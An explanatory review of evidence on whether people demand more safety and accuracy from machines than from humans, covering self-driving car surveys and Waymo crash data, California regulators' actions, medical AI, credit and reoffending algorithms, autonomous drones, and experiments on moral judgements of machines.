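The better-than-average effect is most people's tendency to rate themselves above average on desirable traits and skills. Driving is the classic example. In 1981, the psychologist Ola Svenson found that most participants considered themselves safer and more skilful than the median driver in their group, although at most half can be.

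Participants in the American surveys also rated themselves safer than average. In the first, the median participant thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. In the second, the median participant claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers. The safer people thought they were, the more safety they required of a self-driving car. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, also found that most American drivers wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they believed themselves to be before they would feel reasonably safe in one, buy one or allow them on public roads.

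This requirement is sensible for someone who really is a safe driver, because switching to a car that is 10% safer than average could put them in more danger. Most drivers can also be safer than average if a few very dangerous drivers pull the average down. But no more than half can be safer than the median driver, so answers given as percentiles are better evidence that people overrate themselves.

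In their third study, Shariff and colleagues found that lowering people's opinion of their own driving did not significantly change how safe they required self-driving cars to be. They recruited 1,925 people online and told half of them about the better-than-average effect, giving three examples, including driving. This lowered people's average rating of their own safety from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st and made them less demanding of human drivers. If overrating themselves were what made people so demanding of self-driving cars, they should have become less demanding of those too.

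The second study's results already suggested this. Participants who placed themselves above the median had 86% lower odds of accepting a human driver of median safety than those who did not. For a self-driving car of median safety, the odds were only 42% lower. People seem to judge mainly other people by their own driving. Some of the link between how people rate their own driving and how safe they require self-driving cars to be may arise because those who tend to choose high numbers do so on both questions.

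A newer poll also suggests that confidence in one's own driving is a small part of the explanation. In May 2026, YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) asked 1,112 American adults whether a driverless car or a car driven by a human was currently safer to ride in. When they would be driving themselves, 72% chose the human-driven car and 8% the driverless car. When an average person would be driving, 65% still chose the human-driven car and 7% the driverless car.

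How well people think they drive may matter more when they compare themselves with others. Agarwal, De Freitas and colleagues (2024), in *Acceptance of Automated Vehicles Is Lower for Self than Others*, surveyed a representative sample of 580 Americans, who preferred less automation in their own cars than in other people's. They found the same result with another 193 people. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI*, attribute the difference to people's high opinion of their own driving, since people did not think the technology would work any worse for them.

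Rafe and Das also used national survey data to test whether people who worry about bad driving in their community view AI driving more favourably. Among people with similar general attitudes to AI, those who worried more rated AI's driving slightly higher compared with humans'. But worried people were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which cancelled out almost all of the difference. Reminding the public how badly humans drive may therefore do little to increase support for self-driving cars, although a single survey cannot show cause and effect.

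### Have demands changed since driverless taxis arrived?

Both sets of surveys predate wide driverless taxi service, so almost all respondents had to imagine the car. The timing of the American surveys may also have affected the answers, since Shariff and colleagues ran their third study in May 2018, two months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. They cite American Automobile Association polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018.

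Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of either set of surveys between 2024 and 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from Britain. In DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, people said whether they would use a self-driving car at four levels of safety, each compared with a "competent and careful" human driver.

| Safety of the self-driving car | Share willing to use it |
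|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

More than half would use a car that was slightly safer, which is hard to reconcile with a general demand for a car four or five times as safe. A competent and careful driver is probably safer than the average one, so "slightly safer" is a higher standard in this survey than in the American ones. In another DG Cities survey, from February 2025, support for widespread introduction of self-driving cars almost doubled if they would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10% instead of leaving them unchanged. Neither result measures a double standard, because neither survey included an equally safe human driver as an option.

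The wording may explain much of the contrast with Liu and colleagues' findings. "Slightly safer than a careful driver" sounds reassuring, while "one death a year for every 100,000 people" makes people think about deaths. Someone could welcome a car described the first way but reject the same car described the second way.

As driverless cars have spread, Americans have not become more confident in their safety. Gallup asked in 2018 and in October 2025 what mix of cars would make the roads safest. The share who chose all or mostly driverless cars fell from 28% to 19%, while the share who chose all or mostly human-operated ones rose from 47% to 58% (James, *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*). These polls measure how safe people believe the cars are, not how safe people would require them to be. But such beliefs could lead participants in experiments to doubt that a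 self-driving car is as safe as they are told, as may have happened in the taxi experiments.

Few Americans can yet judge driverless cars from experience. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 5% said they had ridden in one (*5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, 2026), and YouGov found 4% three months later. Gallup found 10%, perhaps because some people counted cars that only assist a driver. Gallup's data suggest that people who have ridden in a driverless car are more likely to think such cars are safe. The ride may have reassured them, but people who already felt safe were also more likely to take one.

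## Do riders and regulators act on these demands?

Enough people ride in driverless taxis to keep a large service busy, although most Americans tell pollsters they would rather not. Waymo, Google's sister company and the largest American operator, gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Well over half of these are probably in California, where Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in September 2026, its busiest month there so far, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

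These figures are consistent with the polls, because Waymo can fill its cars without persuading anyone who doesn't want to ride in one. Half a million rides a week is only about one for every 500 American adults, and regular customers take many of them. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 36% of Americans had already ridden in a driverless car or said they would want to, while 55% said they would not.

### How safe the taxis have been

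According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), Waymo calculates that over 271 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a difference of 841 crashes.

Waymo has an interest in such a result, but independent researchers have found something similar. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) wrote *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. They compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways.

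Until 2025, federal rules made self-driving car companies report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. People leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported. Because counts of reported crashes were therefore not comparable, the researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of them, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars.

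| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four cities | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin (only two Waymo crashes) | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| Injury crashes, all four cities | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

The injury figure is based on 14 Waymo crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 89%. In another seven crashes, nobody recorded whether anyone was hurt. If all seven caused injuries, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 72% below the human rate.

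Part of the advantage arises because nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. The researchers also had to rely on mileage that Waymo supplied voluntarily. Other companies do not publish theirs, so the results apply only to Waymo.

Reductions of 82% and 81% make the cars about 5.6 and 5.3 times as safe as human drivers. Both figures exceed the "four to five times" from the Asian surveys, but that multiple was for deaths and assumed a starting risk far below that of real traffic. The IIHS data are too limited to show much about deaths. No one died in the Waymo crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance.

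### What people say now

In recent national polls, most Americans were reluctant to ride in self-driving cars. These polls include surveys by the motoring organisation AAA (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*), Marist Poll (*Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025*, 2025), and Batur and Pendyala (*America meets the self-driving car*).

| Poll | Adults surveyed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AAA, 2025 | 888 | 13% would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it; about 60% are afraid to |
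| Marist Poll, July 2025 | 1,542 | 56% are unlikely to try a self-driving taxi |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 | 71% would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car |
| Batur and Pendyala, February–March 2026 | 8,567 | 25% would be comfortable riding alone in one |
| YouGov, May 2026 | 1,112 | 55% would not want to ride in one |

The share who trust the technology rose from 9% to 13% in a year but remains below the 15% of 2022, according to Kelley Blue Book. The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) shows that drivers became less comfortable with fully automated taxis and private cars. They became more comfortable with fully automated subways and trains, so a general dislike of automation would not explain the trend.

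Many people who refuse to ride also believe that the cars are dangerous. In YouGov's poll, 34% thought that widespread driverless cars would increase road deaths and injuries, and 21% thought they would reduce them. Only 29% would feel safe as a passenger in a driverless car, compared with 81% in a car driven by a person. Someone who refuses to ride for this reason may be wrong about the risk, but she is not necessarily holding the car to a stricter standard than a human driver.

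In the DG Cities survey, about three quarters of British respondents said they would use a self-driving car if it were much safer than a competent and careful driver. But when YouGov asked 1,000 British adults about driverless taxis, 59% said they would not feel comfortable in one under any circumstances. People may be willing to ride in a hypothetical car that they can assume is safe, but doubt that any real taxi is that safe.

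CoMotion's *Robotaxis’ public opinion problem* (2026) describes a poll in which 53% of Americans said they would never ride in a self-driving taxi, and 42% still refused if assured that it was 100% safe. CoMotion concludes that the taxis must be nearly perfect. But if respondents believed the assurance, the result suggests that even perfect safety would not win over most of those who refuse.

People may object to driverless taxis for reasons other than risk. When YouGov asked about the disadvantages of these taxis, 59% of people chose job losses for drivers, the same share that chose technical malfunctions. In another YouGov poll, 78% of Americans said they would pick a taxi with a human driver if price and convenience were the same. The poll did not measure how much extra safety would outweigh that preference.

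### Does riding change people's minds?

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with riding in one than people who haven't. Pew Research Center found that 40% of past riders would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. Batur and Pendyala also counted people who were only somewhat comfortable, and found that 72% of past riders were comfortable, compared with 21% of everyone else.

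Self-selection could account for the whole gap in comfort between riders and non-riders. About 7% of the adults in Batur and Pendyala's survey had ridden. Even if riding changed nobody's mind, the survey would have produced the same figures if about 20% of comfortable people had ridden, compared with about 2.6% of uncomfortable people. That eightfold difference is plausible, because adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those aged 65 and over, and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college education. Younger and more educated people were also more comfortable with the cars.

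A field experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would offer a free ride to a random half of a group of people who had never taken one, and measure everyone's trust before and after. They would have to compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not, because leaving out the people who turned the ride down would reintroduce self-selection. Even then, the result would show the effect of an uneventful ride, since few passengers would experience a crash.

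Comparing cities avoids part of the problem, because residents do not decide whether Waymo operates where they live. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports a survey of more than 3,000 people. In Waymo's service areas, 52% thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Among parents, 30% inside those areas and 12% outside would let their children ride. But Waymo may choose cities where people already like new technology. A survey of the same city before and after the taxis arrived would be more convincing.

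### How regulators have reacted

Officials have been more permissive than the public would like. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 51% of Americans opposed allowing driverless taxis in their city or town, 31% supported it, and 71% wanted more regulation of driverless cars in general. Waymo nevertheless carries passengers in 15 metropolitan areas. But California's regulators have acted quickly when particular incidents worried them.

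On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Cruise soon halted its driverless service across the country, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

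Teoh and colleagues write that this crash and the fatal Uber crash of 2018 were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the companies' programmes. But the crash was only part of the DMV's case against Cruise. The DMV said that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It said officials at first saw only a video that ended before the car dragged the woman, though Cruise disputed this. A bus company that officials suspected of hiding part of a crash would also be in serious trouble, so the suspension is weak evidence of a stricter standard for machines.

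The restriction on Waymo in November 2026 is a better test, because nobody had been hurt. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Separately, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on another freeway. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways but still allowed them on city streets.

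California's DMV called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept driving into active construction zones despite earlier corrective action and restrictions, Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo replied that the incidents at the construction site had involved no injuries or collisions, but it also stopped freeway driving in its other markets. The California ban was the second time that year that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in the state, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

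If three human taxi drivers had each followed the wrong lane into a closure, the police might have fined them, but California would hardly have banned all their colleagues from freeways, because the colleagues would not necessarily make the same mistake. Waymo's cars run the same software, so an error by three of them is evidence about the rest, and the earlier corrections had evidently not fixed it.

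The federal agency that oversees American trucking and bus companies can order a whole company of human drivers off the road before anyone is hurt if it finds an "imminent hazard", which the law defines as a condition that substantially increases the likelihood of serious injury or death. If a bus company's drivers kept entering construction zones because of faulty training, the agency could treat the company much as California treated Waymo. It is much less certain that the agency would act as quickly after such minor incidents.

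Waymo's good average record also does not resolve the DMV's concern. The IIHS comparison left out freeways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a human at the wheel. And a fleet can have few crashes overall but still handle a rare situation badly, such as a closure with workers on the road.

In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), Jonathan Adkins, who heads this association of American state highway safety offices, complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record. Officials examine the cars' mistakes unusually closely. After a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries, the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation, which it would be unlikely to do for a similar crash by an ordinary driver. But officials have not demanded flawlessness,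 since they let Waymo keep operating after dozens of crashes.

The reporting rules are stricter for machines than for human drivers, but in a less useful way. Companies must report crashes but not the miles their cars drive, so regulators cannot calculate crash rates. They learn about many minor bumps but cannot tell from these reports whether most companies' cars are safer than human drivers.

### Two legal benchmarks

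Britain and Germany have tried to state in advance how safe a self-driving car should be. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and roads safer overall than they would be without such cars. In Germany, an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry proposed in 2017 that the state should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. Its recommendations were not binding.

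The British standard is higher because it excludes bad drivers from the comparison. Suppose people have 100 injury crashes over a certain distance, and would have 60 if everyone drove carefully and competently. A self-driving system with 80 crashes over the same distance would have a positive balance of risks but fall short of the British standard. One with 50 would meet both standards.

Waymo's cars seem to meet the German standard for injuries on the roads that Teoh and colleagues studied. The British standard, which is based on careful and competent drivers, is harder to check because the human crash figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. But on those roads, Waymo would fail to meet it for injury crashes only if careful and competent drivers had less than about a fifth of the average driver's injury crash rate.

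Neither benchmark requires a car to be several times as safe as a person. A car that barely met the British benchmark might be legal but unpopular, since only 37% of people in the DG Cities survey would use a car exactly as safe as a competent and careful driver.

The two standards could also lead to different decisions about the construction closures. A few wrong turns that hurt nobody barely matter if officials only add up harm, but repeatedly entering a closed section of freeway counts against the car if they compare it with a careful and competent driver, even when nobody is there to be hit.

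## Are stricter standards applied in medicine, credit, justice and war?

Outside driving, the evidence for a double standard is mixed. Some small medical studies have found one, but a large German survey found that people are about as strict with human experts as with algorithms. In war, most Americans prefer a human pilot to an autonomous drone, until they learn that the drone is slightly less likely to hit civilians.

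### Medicine

A Copenhagen hospital introduced an AI system to read knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, and the system misclassified its first patient. The team in charge was surprised by its own scepticism after the error. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues then polled staff at a morning meeting in February 2022 on how often it would be acceptable for humans and AI to make mistakes with these X-rays. On average, staff accepted an error rate of 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI (*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, 2023).

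The standard for AI was therefore about 1.7 times as strict, compared with four to five times for deaths caused by cars. In earlier tests, human readers had disagreed with experts on about 10–14% of knee X-rays, and this AI system on about 13%. Staff would accept roughly as many errors from humans as humans already make, but only about half as many from the AI as it already makes.

This result is fragile. The analysis covers only 44 people from one department, including secretaries and administrators. Everyone answered the question about humans first, which may have prompted some to give a lower number for AI. The analysis also excludes one person who would accept error rates of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would make the averages about 11.7% and 8.4%, and judging by the published figures, the difference would probably no longer be statistically significant.

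*Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 16 women at a Stockholm hospital where AI was reading mammograms alongside radiologists in a clinical trial. The women thought a missed cancer was devastating, but they were much more willing to excuse a radiologist than an AI for it, because humans make mistakes. Most expected technology in healthcare to make no mistakes and questioned why a hospital would introduce it otherwise.

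Two women gave another reason for holding AI to a stricter standard. Its errors could be systematic, they said, while a single radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited harm. A few others said that neither humans nor AI could be right every time. Many would accept AI if it found more cancers than radiologists do, a much lower requirement than perfection.

Interviews with 16 people cannot show how common these views are. The interviewer also asked directly whether an AI missing a cancer would be different from a doctor missing one, which may have encouraged the women to look for a difference.

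Patients with eye disease cared much less about whether a human or an AI read their scans. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, asked readers of a British charity's newsletter to rank 13 ways of assessing scans. The options differed in whether a human or an AI read the scan first, whether the reading was checked, how soon the result arrived, and how often readings were wrong (5%, 10% or 20%).

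The researchers used 181 complete rankings to calculate how much each feature added to an option's score. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 5% added 0.79. Replacing an AI first reader with a human added only 0.02, about as much as cutting the error rate by 0.15 percentage points. That difference was not statistically significant. Participants wanted a second reader to check the result, but again had no significant preference between a human and an AI.

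A minority of participants commented that humans should make decisions about humans, but participants who preferred AI may have cancelled them out in that near-zero average. More than half of those who began the survey did not finish it, so the results may also leave out people with different views.

Australian women were more divided about breast screening. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) asked 802 people eligible for screening to choose between pairs of hypothetical programmes. About 40% cared most about accuracy and had no strong views on how a programme used AI. Another 42% were strongly against AI, and 18% were concerned about it.

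Across the whole sample, using AI alone lowered a programme's score by 1.15 compared with using two specialists who could both see the AI's results. Improving the AI from more accurate than 75% of radiologists to more accurate than all of them raised the score by only about 0.55, which would not have made up for removing the specialists.

But this is not clearly a double standard. The researchers told participants the AI's accuracy but not the whole programme's. Two specialists with an AI might find more cancers than the same AI on its own, so participants could reasonably have thought they were choosing the safer programme.

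The standard doctors set for an AI also depends on what it is for. Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists, with a response rate of 16%. Of these, 52% wanted a tool that helps dermatologists diagnose to match or beat the best dermatologist, a standard that almost all dermatologists would fail. Only 38% wanted this of a tool that helps non-specialists screen for melanoma. The difference makes sense because a tool has to be more accurate to improve a specialist's decisions than a non-specialist's.

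### Hiring, reoffending and credit

The best evidence against a general double standard comes from *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021). Interviewers read the questions aloud to a representative sample of 3,086 adults in Germany.

Everyone first answered questions about the Schufa, a company whose algorithm scores people's creditworthiness. Half of the participants, chosen at random, then answered questions about computer programs, and the other half answered questions about human experts, such as a personnel manager. Both groups considered predictions of whether a job applicant is suitable, whether an offender will commit another crime, and whether someone with health insurance lives healthily.

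For each prediction, the survey asked about both kinds of error. For reoffending, people imagined 100 offenders who were at risk of committing another crime. They estimated how many of these the program or expert would mistakenly judge safe, and gave the highest number of such mistakes they would accept. They also answered the same questions about false alarms among 100 offenders who were not at risk.

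People expected algorithms to make about 20 to 30 errors in every 100 cases, but would accept only 5 to 7. They were about as strict with experts. In hiring, they accepted fewer errors from algorithms, but whether the errors came from an algorithm or an expert explained less than 1% of the variation in answers. The differences were also very small for reoffending.

The small gap in hiring may partly reflect higher expectations of algorithms. People thought algorithms would overlook about five fewer suitable applicants in every 100 than experts would, and they may also demand more of a program they expect to do better.

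Age made a clearer difference. People over 29 accepted one or two more errors in 100 from humans than from algorithms, while younger people accepted about four more from algorithms than from humans. The mild double standard among older Germans might therefore fade as a new generation replaces them, but a single survey cannot rule out that people become less tolerant of algorithms as they get older.

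A sample this large would very probably have revealed a gap as wide as the 4.5 percentage points in Copenhagen. The results may differ partly because the Danish staff answered about humans and AI one after the other, whereas each German answered about only one of them for these three predictions. In Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis, people were also less favourable to AI when they judged a human alongside it. Another possible reason is that the Danish department had recently seen its own AI fail.

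The order of questions in the German survey could have hidden part of a double standard. Everyone began with the Schufa, so people in the expert group had just said how many errors they would accept from an algorithm, and some may have repeated the same number for experts.

### Strict with algorithms, or strict with everyone?

Rebitschek and colleagues found that Germans want algorithms to make about a quarter of the errors they think algorithms make. They are similarly hard on personnel managers, so the result for algorithms alone does not show that people are especially hard on machines. The same comparison cannot be made for credit scoring, because the researchers did not ask how many errors people would accept from a human who assesses borrowers.

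Real systems make far more errors than people say they would accept. A common measure of a risk score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Rebitschek and colleagues report 0.68 for COMPAS, a program that American authorities use to review offenders for early release. Schufa reports 0.81 for its credit score.

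If misses and false alarms are equally common, a simplified version of this measure equals 1 minus the error rate. COMPAS would make about 32 errors per 100 predictions and Schufa about 19. A system that made six would need a score of about 0.94. If human experts do no better than the algorithms, they would fail the public's standard too. People may tolerate such experts for the same reason they tolerate ordinary traffic, which they also call too dangerous.

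When an event is rare, even six errors in 100 can produce more false alarms than correct warnings. About 21 in every 1,000 people default on credit within a year. At the average error rates that people accepted, an algorithm would identify 20 of them, but it would also wrongly flag 58 of the 979 who would not default. About three quarters of the people it flagged would therefore be flagged wrongly.

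### Autonomous weapons

Polls about autonomous weapons also often leave out a comparison with weapons controlled by humans. In Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021), 62% of people across 28 countries opposed weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, and 21% supported them. A campaign against such weapons commissioned the poll. Some of the 62% might oppose any air strike, even if a human chose the target.

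In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 Americans in June 2022 to choose between two drones for a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. In the scenario, a commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village. One drone has a remote human pilot who decides what to hit, and the other has a computer program that decides for itself. Either the pilot or the program might mistake civilians for insurgents and kill them.

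The researchers gave different groups different information about that risk, and asked which drone the commander should use.

| What participants learned about the risk to civilians | Share who chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing specific | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | About 13% |
| Slightly lower for the autonomous drone | About 60% |
| Much lower for the autonomous drone | About 65% |

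The last three figures are approximate, because they come from converting the study's odds ratios into percentages.

The 7% partly reflects people's beliefs about safety. Another 300 Americans, who read the version without risk figures, estimated the risk of misidentifying a target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Someone with these beliefs who chooses the piloted drone may simply want to protect civilians.

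When the risks were equal, most people still chose the drone with a human pilot, which looks more like a double standard. But they had to choose one of the drones, so even a weak preference for a human could have determined their answer. Many of the preferences probably were weak, since nearly half of participants chose the autonomous drone when its risk was only slightly lower.

Making the autonomous drone much safer persuaded few more participants to choose it, and the further increase was not statistically significant. About a third of participants still chose the pilot. Some of them may have doubted the risk figures, but others were apparently willing to put more civilians at risk to keep a human in control.

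Worries about accountability do not seem to explain this reluctance. Among participants told that the risks were equal, those also told that military officers would be held accountable for unlawful killings were no more likely to choose the autonomous drone. Yet in a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone. People may recognise the problem but give it little weight when choosing a drone.

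Moral objections probably matter more. In the same survey, 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a human pilot to do so. Some participants in the main experiment wrote that only humans should make such decisions, or that computers lack compassion. Participants who were more concerned about human dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many seemed willing to set that concern aside if the drone was safer.

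*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports on a new experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, so the earlier result probably did not depend on the targets being insurgents. Overall support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

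Many people still oppose autonomous killing when they are told nothing about relative risk. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People who objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less supportive of this use, but that objection was much less strongly related to their views on military AI in general. Some of the opposition therefore seems to come from objections to a machine making the decision to kill, rather than from concern about how often it would be wrong.

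Chan and Kurtis (2026) registered an experiment, *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, that may measure more directly how much better than humans AI must be for people to accept it in war and in court. It was designed for about 1,500 Americans, each asked about either autonomous weapons or AI judges. Participants first say whether they would accept the AI if it did as well as humans, and then whether they would accept it if it did 1%, 5%, 10% and so on, up to 100%, better. They can refuse at every level. Some are asked about an AI that acts alone, and others about one that works under human oversight. The researchers planned to finish collecting answers by the end of May 2026 but do not appear to have published any results.

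### Comparing the fields

The existing studies cannot show in which field people are strictest, because they differ in method as well as subject. Danish staff named an acceptable error rate for humans and then for AI, each German participant named one for either experts or algorithms, and Americans had to choose a drone. But when participants knew the error rates of both options, as in the eye-scan and drone studies, a lower error rate usually mattered more to them than whether a human or a machine was responsible.

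| Field | Study | How people treated the machine compared with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Knee X-rays | Lenskjold and colleagues | Accepted 6.8% errors from AI and 11.3% from humans |
| Eye scans | Clinton and colleagues | No significant preference for a human reader over AI |
| Hiring | Rebitschek and colleagues | Accepted slightly fewer errors from algorithms |
| Reoffending | Rebitschek and colleagues | Little or no difference |
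| Credit | Rebitschek and colleagues | Unknown, because the survey had no human comparison |
| Drone strikes | Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka | Mostly chose the pilot at equal risk, but the autonomous drone if it was slightly safer |

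## How do people react when a machine chooses to gamble?

Hidalgo and colleagues asked Americans to judge how a politician or an algorithm responded to a tsunami approaching a town of 10,000 people. The decision-maker could try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success, or save half the town for certain. If a failed evacuation saves nobody, both choices save 5,000 people on average. Neither is an error like misreading an X-ray, so the decision depends on risk appetite.

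The case had six versions, which differed in who decided and what happened. The table shows who came out ahead on each question.

| Question | Gamble fails | Gamble succeeds | Half of the town saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose decision was more moral? | Politician's | Politician's | No clear difference |
| Whom did people like more? | Politician | Politician | No clear difference |
| Whom would people rather hire? | Politician | Politician | No clear difference |
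| Whose action was more intentional? | No clear difference | Politician's | Politician's |

After the failed evacuation, people on average rated the politician's decision as morally right and the algorithm's as morally wrong. They also rated the algorithm's decision as more harmful, although the deaths were the same in both versions. Hidalgo reports that they wanted to hire the politician but not the algorithm.

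Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people see a politician who fails as someone who tried to do right by everybody, and an algorithm that fails as a defective system. People may also suspect that the algorithm got the odds wrong or ran the evacuation badly, though that would not easily explain why it also got less credit than the politician when everyone survived.

People judged the algorithm less favorably than the politician only when it gambled. The table compares the algorithm with the politician, not gambling with playing safe, so it doesn't show that people prefer cautious algorithms. They may think better of an algorithm that gambles and wins than of one that plays safe.

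The researchers found similar results with a forest fire and a hurricane. People also judged machines more harshly than humans in some scenarios that gave no odds. In one, the manager or algorithm running a central bank raises interest rates to prevent inflation, and then the stock market falls and unemployment rises. In another, a human or AI police officer sets an ambush where a drug deal is expected, and the shoot-out kills or injures several civilians.

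### Intentions and outcomes

*How Humans Judge Machines* sums up its many experiments in a rule: people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. The rule comes from a statistical model of more than 27,000 responses, in which people rated how wrong an action was (W), how harmful (H) and how intentional (I), all converted to scales from 0 to 1:

W = B₁H + B₂I + B₃HI

The last term lets harm count for more when the action seems intentional. B₁ is 0.345 for machines and 0.182 for humans, while B₃ is 0.303 for machines and 0.513 for humans. A one-unit increase in harm therefore raises the wrongness of an action by 0.345 + 0.303I for a machine and 0.182 + 0.513I for a human. Harm counts for more against the machine unless the action seems very intentional, with I above about 0.78.

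This explains why people can be harsher on machines for accidents but harsher on humans for deliberate wrongs. Hidalgo's participants judged a human songwriter who plagiarised lesser-known artists more severely than an AI that did the same. They also judged biased hiring slightly more severely when a human did it.

The rule is harder to apply to gambles. The politician intends to evacuate the town but doesn't intend anyone to die, so it is unclear what a rating of "intentional" refers to. People rated the failed evacuation as about equally intentional whether the politician or the algorithm ordered it. If the rule explains why they judged the algorithm more harshly, they must have excused it less than the politician for the same perceived intention.

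The model also cannot show that harm causes people to judge machines severely. The same participants rated harm, intention and wrongness, and someone who disapproves of an algorithm's decision may call it more harmful for that reason. The researchers call one of the model's assumptions "heroic", because all three ratings depend on whether a human or a machine acted.

### Machines that seem able to plan

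People might judge machines more as they judge humans if the machines seemed to have more of a mind. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, tested this by describing a character called Alice as either a human or one of four machines. The machine descriptions differed in whether Alice had agency (the ability to plan and act) and whether she had experience (the ability to feel things such as pain or guilt).

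The researchers analysed answers from 625 British participants, who each judged Alice's actions in nine cases, including the failed tsunami evacuation and the falling-tree accident. Describing the machine as having agency brought judgements of it closer to judgements of the human. On the scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between the two fitted models fell from 0.068 to 0.030. Describing the machine as able to feel had no consistent effect.

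The next table applies the fitted models to two invented cases with the same severe harm (H = 0.8), one apparently accidental (I = 0.1) and the other apparently deliberate (I = 0.9).

| Predicted wrongness, from 0 to 1 | Accident | Deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Machine with agency | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Machine without agency | 0.52 | 0.70 |

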